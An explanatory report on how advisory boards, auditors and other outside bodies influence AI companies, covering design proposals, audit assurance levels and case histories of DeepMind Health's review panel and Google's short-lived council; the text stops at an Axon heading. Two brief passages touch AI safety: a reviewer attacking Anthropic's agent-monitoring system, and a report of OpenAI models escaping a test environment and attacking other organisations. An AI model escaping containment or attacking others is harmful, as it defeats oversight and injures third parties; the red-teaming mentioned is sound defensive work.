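# How outside experts advise and challenge AI companies, and the Partnership on AI

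## Who the outside experts are and what influence means

AI companies take advice and criticism from people they do not employ. Psychologists advise OpenAI on healthy use of ChatGPT, research organisations test new models before release, and civil society groups meet company staff to write shared guidance. Some serve at the company's invitation, while others work through a forum the company joined or a separate body with its own powers. The important question is whether they change what a company builds and releases.

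A company that develops a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, knows far more about that model than anyone else. Its staff hold the test results and records of failures, and its executives decide when to release it. But much of the risk falls on other people, who "have little ability to scrutinize or contest" the outcomes, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of these companies. Brundage and colleagues also see a conflict of interest, because the same managers who pursue speed and market position judge whether a system is too risky to release. Outsiders can avoid that conflict, and they may notice a danger that a close-knit team has persuaded itself to dismiss. But they depend on the company for most of the information they need.

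### Five kinds of outside body

An advisory board is a group of outsiders that a company appoints to give advice it is free to reject. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces one whose members specialize in fields such as psychology, child health and human-computer interaction and meet regularly with company staff. OpenAI writes in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

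An oversight body has at least one formal power over a company, such as the power to make binding decisions, veto the company's decisions or appoint directors. The usual example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's rulings on Facebook and Instagram posts. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier knew of no other ethics board that could bind its company when they surveyed the field in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most AI companies had documented no independent mechanism for formal oversight of AI safety decisions.

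An independent reviewer is an outside person or organisation that examines a company's systems, evidence or claims and reports a judgement. METR, a research nonprofit, is one example. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Reviewers mostly answer questions of fact, such as whether a safeguard works, while an advisory board more often tells a company what it should do.

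In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments work out shared guidance. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, is the best-known such forum in AI. Its guidance is voluntary and addresses a whole field, so a member company can help write it without changing its own practices.

An industry body is an association of companies, with no seats reserved for other groups. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models. They can compare safety practices with competitors who know the technology from the inside, as few civil society groups do. But people harmed by a model have no representative in the forum, and its members share an interest in how strictly governments regulate them.

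### From advice to changed conduct

An outsider's view changes what a company does only if every one of several steps succeeds. The outsider needs access to information and has to reach a finding. Someone with authority must then hear the finding and decide to act on it. Finally, staff have to carry out the decision, and the change has to last.

A company's greatest advantage over outside experts is its control over access to information. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company might withhold information, overemphasise the convenient parts, deliver it late or hide what matters in long documents, and that it might do some of this unintentionally. An external board is especially vulnerable to this because it sees only public material and whatever the company chooses to share. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes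 letting reviewers report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information.

Access also depends on a company's employees. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to work closely with outside safety organisations. The letter gives only their side, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right about the firings, a contract that promises access is of little use if the engineers who understand the system will not talk to outside experts.

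Once they have the material, outsiders need time and skill to reach a conclusion. Schuett and colleagues warn that a part-time board may be unable to review a company's risk management properly. If the quorum or required majority is too high, the board could also fail to adopt certain decisions, which could bias it towards inaction. Brundage and colleagues note that a company can technically keep its promise of a review while setting the scope so narrowly that the critical risks go unexamined.

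A sound finding still has to reach someone who can act on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. It also reports that the company at first dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on such reports. The two employees had better access to executives than almost any adviser could expect. The newspaper describes them as ignored, but it also reports that the executives replied that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on time. If so, the warning reached the executives, and the failure was their decision not to act on it.

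At that step a company may understand the advice and still refuse it. Sometimes it will be right to, since advisers can be wrong and do not bear the consequences of delay. An advisory board usually cannot force the directors to follow its advice. Even a contract that makes a board's decisions binding has limits, because the worst legal consequence of defying it is contractual liability, and a rich company could in principle pay and carry on.

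It is easiest to confirm that a company has acted on outside experts' findings when they identify a specific fault. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. A company can much more easily agree to broader advice, such as strengthening its safety culture, and then do little. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan, and later report on their progress.

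Persistence is the step people most easily forget. Developers update their systems constantly, so an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Advisory bodies may not last either. Google closed its 2019 advisory council about a week after announcing it.

### Four levels of influence

Outside experts have the least influence when they are only consulted, because the company need not act on their answers. They can do a lot of work without gaining any control, a distinction that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw from government-run testing exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Kenyan staff appear as co-authors of the report, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published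 record shows no Kenyan team running a model.

Outsiders have somewhat more influence when the company has a duty to respond, meaning it must answer their advice publicly and say what it will do and why. The company can still reject the advice, but it has to give reasons that other people can check and later cite against it.

Outsiders who can publish have an audience that the company does not control. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between saying nothing about a review, stating only that it took place, publishing a summary report and publishing a detailed one. They favour the detailed report. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, while the reviewer would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Publication can change a decision through customers, regulators or the company's own staff. Resignation works in a similar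 way, and Schuett and colleagues add that employees who threaten to leave can be a serious danger to a company short of talent.

At the highest level, outsiders can block a company's action, by a veto or a binding decision. Their judgement then replaces the company's own on the matters the power covers, which may be few. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on a post, but that power does not let it stop Meta from releasing an AI model. A group with the right to publish on everything could well affect more of a company's conduct than one with a veto over something minor.

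None of the four levels guarantees access. Even a board with a veto may learn of a product from the press, too late to block it.

### Independence, capture and ethics washing

Independence is how far a body's funding, appointments, information and survival lie outside the control of the company it judges. A body can be independent in one respect and not in another. Adan and colleagues say that independent evaluators of AI systems must be free to choose methods, interpret results and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must be stable enough to keep going. In the study by Adan and colleagues of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed the tests but did not control resources such as computing power, funding and access to models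 never achieved more than partial independence.

Money is the most familiar threat to a reviewer's independence. Brundage and colleagues argue that a reviewer's fee should not depend on the result, but a reviewer may still expect to lose the next contract, or its access, if its report is harsh. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once that client supplies 10 or 15 percent of the audit firm's annual fees. A specialist reviewer might struggle to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier AI companies.

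Capture happens when a body comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to check. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes its definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who wrote of special interests affecting state intervention. Capture can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators often know much less than the firms they regulate and find it hard not to defer to them. A company's advisers are, if anything, more exposed, because the company writes their briefings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects several remedies, including pooled funding for audits, rotating reviewers so they do not grow too familiar with one company, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

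Ethics washing is the use of ethical bodies or language to gain credit or avoid regulation without changing conduct. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) says that ethics then becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The Partnership on AI has faced this charge. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT graduate student who had collaborated with the Partnership. He came to see talk of "ethical AI" as part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. This is one participant's judgement about motive, which is hard to prove. Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2022) warns of the opposite error, in which critics grow so used to exposing hollow ethics that they dismiss moral reasoning altogether.

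Capture and ethics washing can occur separately, because capture happens to the outside body and ethics washing is something the company does. A company can use even a board that resists capture to improve its reputation, by advertising the board's existence and ignoring its advice.

### Why effects are hard to establish

An outside body has changed a company's conduct only if the company would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe what the company would have done. OpenAI's plan for an erotic "adult mode" in ChatGPT shows how hard this makes it to judge influence, even when the outcome looks like a clear success for the advisers.

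Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the erotic mode in October 2025. In January 2026 the company briefed its well-being council on the plan, and the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The members argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the protections. In March OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely.

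The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pressure from all three groups. It also notes that OpenAI shut down its video app Sora the same week, so a wider retrenchment may have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the company's age check mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 percent of cases. The investors and the faulty age check might have been enough to stop the plan without the council, or perhaps the council's vote gave staff and investors the argument they needed. The press accounts don't establish which explanation is right. They do show that the January vote did not end the plan by itself, and "indefinitely" leaves OpenAI free to revive it.

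The advice leaked in that case, but much expert advice stays confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that developers generally hire outside assessors under individually negotiated contracts with strict secrecy terms, and that they sometimes do not disclose who the assessors are. The public then has to rely on what the company chooses to say. For example, OpenAI credits experts with shaping the tone of the messages that ChatGPT's parental controls send to families. This is quite plausible, but outsiders can't judge how much the experts changed without seeing the earlier drafts.

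Companies also choose their advisers. If a company picks people who already share its outlook, it will often agree with them, and the agreement will look like influence. Companies that invite scrutiny may also have been more careful than their rivals to begin with. In that case, anyone who simply compared companies with and without advisory boards would credit the boards with a difference that existed before the boards did.

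Both sides also have reason to claim success, even if a year of meetings changed nothing. The company gains a reputation for listening, and the advisers can tell their funders, their colleagues and themselves that the time was well spent.

Even an honest account would miss some effects. Engineers who expect a review may strengthen a safeguard beforehand, so the reviewers find nothing wrong and appear to have achieved nothing. Schuett and colleagues worry about the opposite effect, that a company's own teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it.

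Several kinds of evidence bear on this problem. Design theory uses incentives to predict which arrangements should give outsiders power, and case histories show who gave way in particular disputes. Legal records and tracked decisions show whether a company did what a body told it to do. Members' own reports describe changes in practice from the inside, while published reviews and an accident investigation record what outsiders found and how the company replied. Experiments in other industries can compare firms under different inspection rules, which is the closest anyone gets to seeing what a firm would have done under other rules.

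## What design proposals say would give outsiders power

Anyone designing an outside body for an AI company has to decide what it may do, who sits on it, who pays for it and whether the company must obey it. Design proposals answer these questions mostly by reasoning about incentives, with a few examples from technology companies and some research from older industries.

### Five questions about a board

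Schuett and colleagues sort the choices under five questions: what a board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who its members are, how it decides and what resources it needs. They use "ethics board" to cover advisory boards, oversight bodies and committees of employees. They judge each option by whether it would reduce the risk of serious harm to large groups of people, and give little attention to the company's finances and reputation.

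Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the company's directors, overseeing the release of models and research, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's overall risk management, interpreting its ethics principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Overseeing releases matters especially because the company can still stop a release at that point. Advising the directors could have a wider effect, since they influence decisions about research priorities, new investors and military partnerships, but it helps only if the directors take risk seriously. An engineer whose manager threatens to fire her for reporting a flaw may trust an independent board more than anyone in her own company. Schuett and colleagues find this whistleblowing role very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

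The legal form largely determines how independent a board can be. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make the board's decisions binding. It could also serve several companies and learn from all of them. An internal board consists of employees, who get information more easily and understand how the company works. But senior managers can disband it at any time, and a member who opposes a profitable plan has to worry about her job. More independent boards therefore tend to know less about the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this gap, such as letting board members sit in on research meetings and inviting engineers to board meetings.

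A company can also weaken an external board by picking every new member, which lets it gradually change the board's direction. Schuett and colleagues would usually have a special committee choose the first members and let the board choose their successors. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. Senior people can more easily get information from executives and be heard by them, which matters most on a board that can only advise. Celebrities add glamour that the company can use in its publicity.

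Even a well-chosen member can do little in a few hours a year. The police-technology company Axon held two official meetings a year with its former ethics board and paid members $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Full-time members would understand a company much better, but Schuett and colleagues expect few qualified people could take such a job. If a board can hold urgent meetings only at the company's request, it may also be unable to respond to an emergency the company would prefer to handle alone.

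Schuett and colleagues think that binding decisions would probably make an ethics board more effective, and that a company that accepted them would show a more credible commitment to safety. But they expect many companies to refuse because they would lose power, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. These objections concern whether companies would agree to such a board. Schuett and colleagues say less about whether it would decide well, though they note that a powerful board would itself need oversight. One compromise would let the directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority, so only a unanimous board of directors could overrule a unanimous ethics board.

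A company that funds its board directly can use the money as leverage, so Schuett and colleagues prefer an indirect route, such as the trust that Meta funded several years in advance for its Oversight Board. A board may need to hire lawyers, auditors or academic testers, but it gains little by paying for an audit that the company would have commissioned anyway.

Schuett and colleagues regard even a good board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work others already do. Their reasons are sensible, but they did not measure whether some board designs reduced risk more than others. Their examples of external boards come mainly from Meta, Google and Axon.

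### How much an auditor could find out

A board relies on other people to tell it how a company's systems behave, but auditors could find out directly. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

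They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might establish that a company's public chatbot is well controlled and never see a riskier model that employees use internally. A model can also become more dangerous when engineers connect it to new tools or relax a filter.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on a given audit. A level indicates how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

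At AAL-1, limited assurance, auditors examine one system for a few weeks or months. They query several versions of the model through its API, the interface that outside software uses, and can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and answers. They also see some internal documents and interview key staff. This should reveal obvious faults, such as a model that readily writes working attack code. But the auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them, so they could miss a gap between written policy and daily practice and would not detect deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that such an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

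An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months, and auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see part of the model's inner workings, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff across several departments, and check that the model under study is the one customers use. They could confirm, for example, that the company followed its own procedure before a particular release. They should catch sloppiness and cherry-picked test results, but they could miss an undisclosed training run. The audit might cost $1 million or more.

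At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any system, process or decision. The auditors review major decisions as the company makes them and check its records of computing power, which should expose a large secret training run. Someone other than the company must pay their fees. They would detect most concealment, but a company could still fool them by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

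At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Whistleblowers can earn bounties for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this level of assurance "treaty-grade" and suggest using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion might still succeed. Audits at either of the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

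In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach it. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

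According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. As the title suggests, access does not guarantee useful results. Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

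Even an AAL-4 auditor would have no power to stop a release, so advocates of auditing look to people who can make a bad report cost a company money. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits and develop standards for them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI does not conduct audits itself. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to pay 14 staff for two years. Brundage told Kahn that business customers, insurers and investors might all demand audits, and that regulation or an international agreement could require them. For instance, an insurer could refuse to cover an unaudited company. One of AVERI's funders is an AI insurance company that writes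 its own standards and sees auditing as a way to check compliance with them. Several of the paper's co-authors also work for organisations that could carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well and have an interest in demand for it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access may still go easy on a client it is afraid to lose. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. They concluded that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards.

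HireVue and Pymetrics, which sell hiring software, could both truthfully say that outsiders had audited them, but each company helped shape its audit. HireVue commissioned its audit and controlled the scope. The auditors reviewed documents about only one of its job assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models, and anyone who wanted to see the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Pymetrics helped frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit".

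Raji and colleagues would rather have a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund. Research from other industries supports this, including a randomised trial that changed who paid environmental auditors. They also propose an oversight board for the auditors themselves, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. The board could discipline bad auditors, stop them from selling other services to clients they audit, and perhaps make them rotate between clients. The evidence on rotation is more mixed. Auditors who know a client well tend to be more lenient, but a new auditor needs a long time to learn how a large technology company works.

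Academics, journalists and campaigners have exposed serious faults in facial recognition and advertising systems without a contract or the companies' consent. Companies cannot dismiss these outsiders, but they can obstruct their work. Researchers at New York University who were studying Facebook's ad delivery received a cease-and-desist order, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They argue that trade secrets do not justify refusing access, since regulators can arrange for auditors to query a model without receiving a copy. They admit that their evidence from other fields is selective and that the parts of a design may work only in combination. For example, access may matter only when the auditor is also independent.

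Four years later the complaint had hardly changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because British and American government institutes also test models. The paper proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

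### Ethics washing and the case for imperfect bodies

Better design would not satisfy critics who suspect that companies set up such bodies to avoid regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that ethics is an easy substitute for governments that cannot or will not regulate technology. Companies like it too, because nobody can sue them for breaking an ethical commitment, and they can call themselves ethical even when they have a legal case to answer. His example is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference that the company behaved ethically. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

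Wagner would keep ethical initiatives, but he separates "thin" ones from "thick" ones, which must meet at least six conditions. Thick initiatives involve outsiders early and regularly, provide for independent external oversight, and explain their decisions. They also apply a stable set of standards and can justify choosing them, never treat ethics as a replacement for human rights, and state what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. An ordinary advisory board might meet only the first condition.

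Bietti warns critics of ethics washing not to dismiss moral reasoning altogether, and objects that some people now treat moral philosophy as public relations, a rival to political organising or ivory-tower talk. She sees moral philosophy as a way to question any practice, one that doesn't commit anyone to a particular board or scheme of self-regulation. This defends philosophy well but does little to defend ethics boards, because critics could use moral philosophy to question them too.

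Even a weak board can be useful in practice, because it can bring in information the company lacks. Raji and colleagues point out that internal teams tend to look after customers and regulators, so a firm that sells policing software thinks first of the police and may overlook the people they stop. A weak board can also draw the company into public commitments that others invoke later. Schuett and colleagues expect ethics principles to work better when they are public, because civil society can then hold the company to them. Facebook, for example, had said that it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, but repeated outside audits showed that the discrimination continued. The promise strengthened the auditors' case, and without their audits Facebook might have gone on taking credit for it.

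Critics may answer that a company can turn an outside standard into an advertisement too. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, but it did not answer the legal and ethical objections to how it had collected its images.

Much of this disagreement is about what would happen without the imperfect body. A new board that persuades a parliament to delay a strict law it was about to pass may do more harm than good, even if the board's members are sincere. But if no law was coming, even a little extra information the board provides is a gain.

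### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a product launch is worth 10 to a company, in arbitrary units. The figures below are illustrative, and the company itself bears every cost in them.

| Situation | Expected cost of launching | Gain after costs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company relies on its own estimate | 6 | 4 | Launch |
| Advisers show that the cost is really 9 | 9 | 1 | Launch |
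| There is also a 50% chance that the advisers publish, which would cost 3 more | 10.5 | −0.5 | Stop |
| The company first dissolves the board, at a cost of 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | Launch |

In the second row, the advisers are right and the company believes them, but it launches anyway. Private advice alone would stop this launch only if the advisers showed that it would harm the company by more than 10. Harm to other people counts in the company's decision only as far as it affects the company through lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' consciences, so a launch can be worthwhile for the company and bad for everyone else.

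The right to publish adds half of 3, or 1.5, to the expected loss, which is more than the remaining gain of 1. If the chance of publication were below one in three, the company would still launch. The threat also has to depend on what the company does. If the advisers were equally likely to publish the same damaging report whether or not the company launched, stopping would not reduce its expected loss, and it would launch. American accounting law creates the right incentive, because the oversight board keeps certain criticisms of an audit firm private if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months.

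The company gains by dissolving the board because it avoids an expected loss of 1.5 and loses only 0.5 by doing so. The loss from dissolving the board would have to exceed 1 to prevent the launch. Long-term funding through a trust and a ban on removing members for their decisions would both increase that loss. Another solution is to let advisers publish after the company has dismissed them. The company would then lose 0.5 by dissolving the board and still face the expected loss of 1.5, for a total of 11, so it would do better to leave the board alone.

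A veto that the company cannot escape would stop the launch even if the launch were worth 100. But the company would defy a contractual veto, even on this launch, if the penalty were less than 1. Vetoes also make advisers' mistakes more harmful. Suppose the true cost was 6 and the advisers wrongly feared 12. A veto would block a launch that should have gone ahead, whereas the threat of publication would raise the company's expected cost only to 7.5, so it would still launch. A right to publish is therefore safer when advisers may be wrong, and a veto makes more sense where a mistaken launch could do irreversible harm.

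In real companies, executives disagree, employees threaten to leave, and advisers sometimes persuade a director that a profitable plan is wrong. This calculation leaves out those influences because it treats a company as a single decision-maker.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If incentives matter as much as these proposals assume, advisory boards with no leverage beyond their advice should succeed mostly when following it requires little sacrifice or when the company was already close to changing its mind. Several well-documented cases of companies giving up valuable launches on private advice alone would count against this.

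Boards that a company can easily close are likely to disappear, lose members or be bypassed soon after they oppose something the company badly wants. Boards with secure funding and protected members are likely to survive such disputes more often. Companies will probably obey binding decisions in most cases where defiance would hurt them badly, but they will probably also grant boards the power to make such decisions only over narrow matters.

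Auditors chosen and paid by someone other than the company would probably report more serious faults than auditors the company selects, if both had similar access. Companies would probably also fix more of the faults that outsiders are free to publish than comparable faults that stay confidential.

If Wagner's suspicion is right, companies will advertise their outside bodies and cite them when arguing against regulation, while their products stay much the same. If the practical defence of weak boards is right, there should be cases in which a company changed what it was doing after regulators, journalists or employees quoted an old commitment back to it.

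## Case histories of company advisory boards

When DeepMind created a health unit in February 2016, it gave a group of outsiders many of the terms recommended in the design proposals, including their own budget and complete freedom to publish. It shut the group down less than three years later. Advisory boards at Axon and OpenAI had weaker terms. The public learned of the Axon board's sharpest objections through a mass resignation, and of the OpenAI board's through a leak.

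### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company Google bought in 2014, built an app called Streams to alert doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, which is sudden kidney damage with few early symptoms. Streams used no AI at that stage, and the controversy was about patient data. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app. New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and many people feared that Google would obtain the records.

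DeepMind asked nine people to scrutinise the work of its health unit. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel, and the others included Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, and the technology investor Eileen Burbidge. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us" and that he had known none of the nine beforehand.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) set out its terms in its first annual report. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year, which it could spend on a secretariat and outside experts without asking for approval. The reviewers chose what to investigate, signed no non-disclosure agreements and could talk to the press at any time. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. They also read the company's hospital contracts in full, including passages the public could not see. Hetan Shah,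 executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies should copy the arrangement.

The panel used part of its budget to hire a security firm, First Base Technologies, which examined the app and its software for two weeks and visited the data centre. The firm found 11 weaknesses, one of medium severity and the rest low, and the panel published the firm's reports. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that he asked Microsoft Health whether it would allow the same thing. Microsoft Health said it didn't need to, because it knew its software was secure.

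The reviewers also hired a lawyer to examine the Royal Free data transfer. He concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, agreed about DeepMind's role and ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. She announced this a day before the reviewers published their report.

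medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, was less satisfied. It insisted that DeepMind itself was still breaking the law and had known since the previous December that its processing was unlawful. Jon Baines, who chaired the National Association of Data Protection Officers, generally approved of the panel's findings. But he pointed out that none of its members specialised in data protection, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*. This was an odd gap, because the panel spent much of its first year on a data protection dispute.

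#### What the reviewers changed

A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked what the company had done about its advice. The panel said DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses, although DeepMind's list described several fixes as still planned. The company argued that other design choices had already made the weaknesses harmless. DeepMind had also published its new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil, as the panel had recommended.

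The panel saw the biggest change in how DeepMind dealt with patients. In 2017 it had criticised the company for doing too little to involve the public. By 2018 DeepMind had a group of more than 50 patients and carers advising it, and had held a day-long meeting to work out its values with them. An outside expert the panel hired to review this work thought it put DeepMind ahead of others in its field. The panel still complained that the group lacked diversity, and that DeepMind paid members in shop vouchers, which are least useful to the poorest people.

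The reviewers were not solely responsible for these changes, because others were pressing DeepMind at the same time. The company replaced its original data agreement with the Royal Free in November 2016, after the press criticism but months before the panel's first report. By the time that report appeared, it had also published its Royal Free contracts and begun holding events for patients. When it admitted that "we got that wrong" about its early approach to the health service, it was responding to the Information Commissioner. The panel's influence is clearest on narrower matters, such as sending a security firm into the data centre and publishing the results, which probably no one else would have done.

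The panel's independence weakened a little in its second year. Members had originally worked unpaid to show that they were independent, but as the work grew more complex they proposed an honorarium of £6,157 a year, and DeepMind agreed. DeepMind's head of applied AI also gained the final decision on new reviewers, and the panel promised the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. The notice period seems reasonable, since it let the company reply without letting it block publication. The power over appointments was more dangerous, because DeepMind could have used it to keep out difficult people.

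#### The closure

In its 2018 report, the panel examined DeepMind Health's relationship with Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google. It asked what would happen if Alphabet ordered the unit to do something it had promised never to do, or if a new chief executive dropped the promises. It recommended that DeepMind Health explain how it intended to make money, specify what data could ever pass to the rest of Alphabet, and find ways to protect its public commitments from a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

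The panel published this advice in June 2018. On 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data, but they did not mention the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form, because it was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel or for publishing its contracts with the health service, so Google might not continue even the practices that DeepMind had adopted on the panel's advice.

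There may also have been friction. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. This doesn't prove that Google absorbed the unit to get rid of its critics. The panel cost very little, and Google had an ordinary business reason for the move because it hoped to sell the unit's product worldwide. But the reviewers had no contract or trust fund to keep them in place once Google wanted to reorganise.

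Huppert calls the results "a mixed bag". He is sure that the panel improved how DeepMind Health operated, but he doubts that it persuaded the public to trust the company. He also describes an unexpected drawback of refusing to sign confidentiality agreements. DeepMind Health could tell the reviewers anything about itself, but nobody could tell them about Alphabet's plans, which were covered by such agreements. The reviewers therefore knew least about the part of the business that later closed the panel. A board might avoid this by agreeing to keep certain facts secret while remaining free to publish its conclusions.

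### Google's council

Google's own board was much shorter-lived. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on difficult questions under its AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former American diplomat. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

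Another member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees objected to her because she opposed legal protections for transgender people, and more than 2,000 of them signed a petition to remove her. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher on the council, resigned within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had held a meeting.

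Google closed the council before it gave any advice. Thousands of employees, whom Google could not easily replace, got the company to abandon a public commitment in nine days. The council's members had no comparable leverage over Google, and no fixed terms that would have made the council harder to close when keeping it became awkward.

Google had picked all the members itself. An independent selection committee might have avoided this dispute, but if a company wants advisers with a wide range of political views, some of its staff will find some of them objectionable, whoever chooses them. If the company lets staff remove those advisers, it may end up with a board that agrees with the staff.

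### Axon's AI Ethics Board

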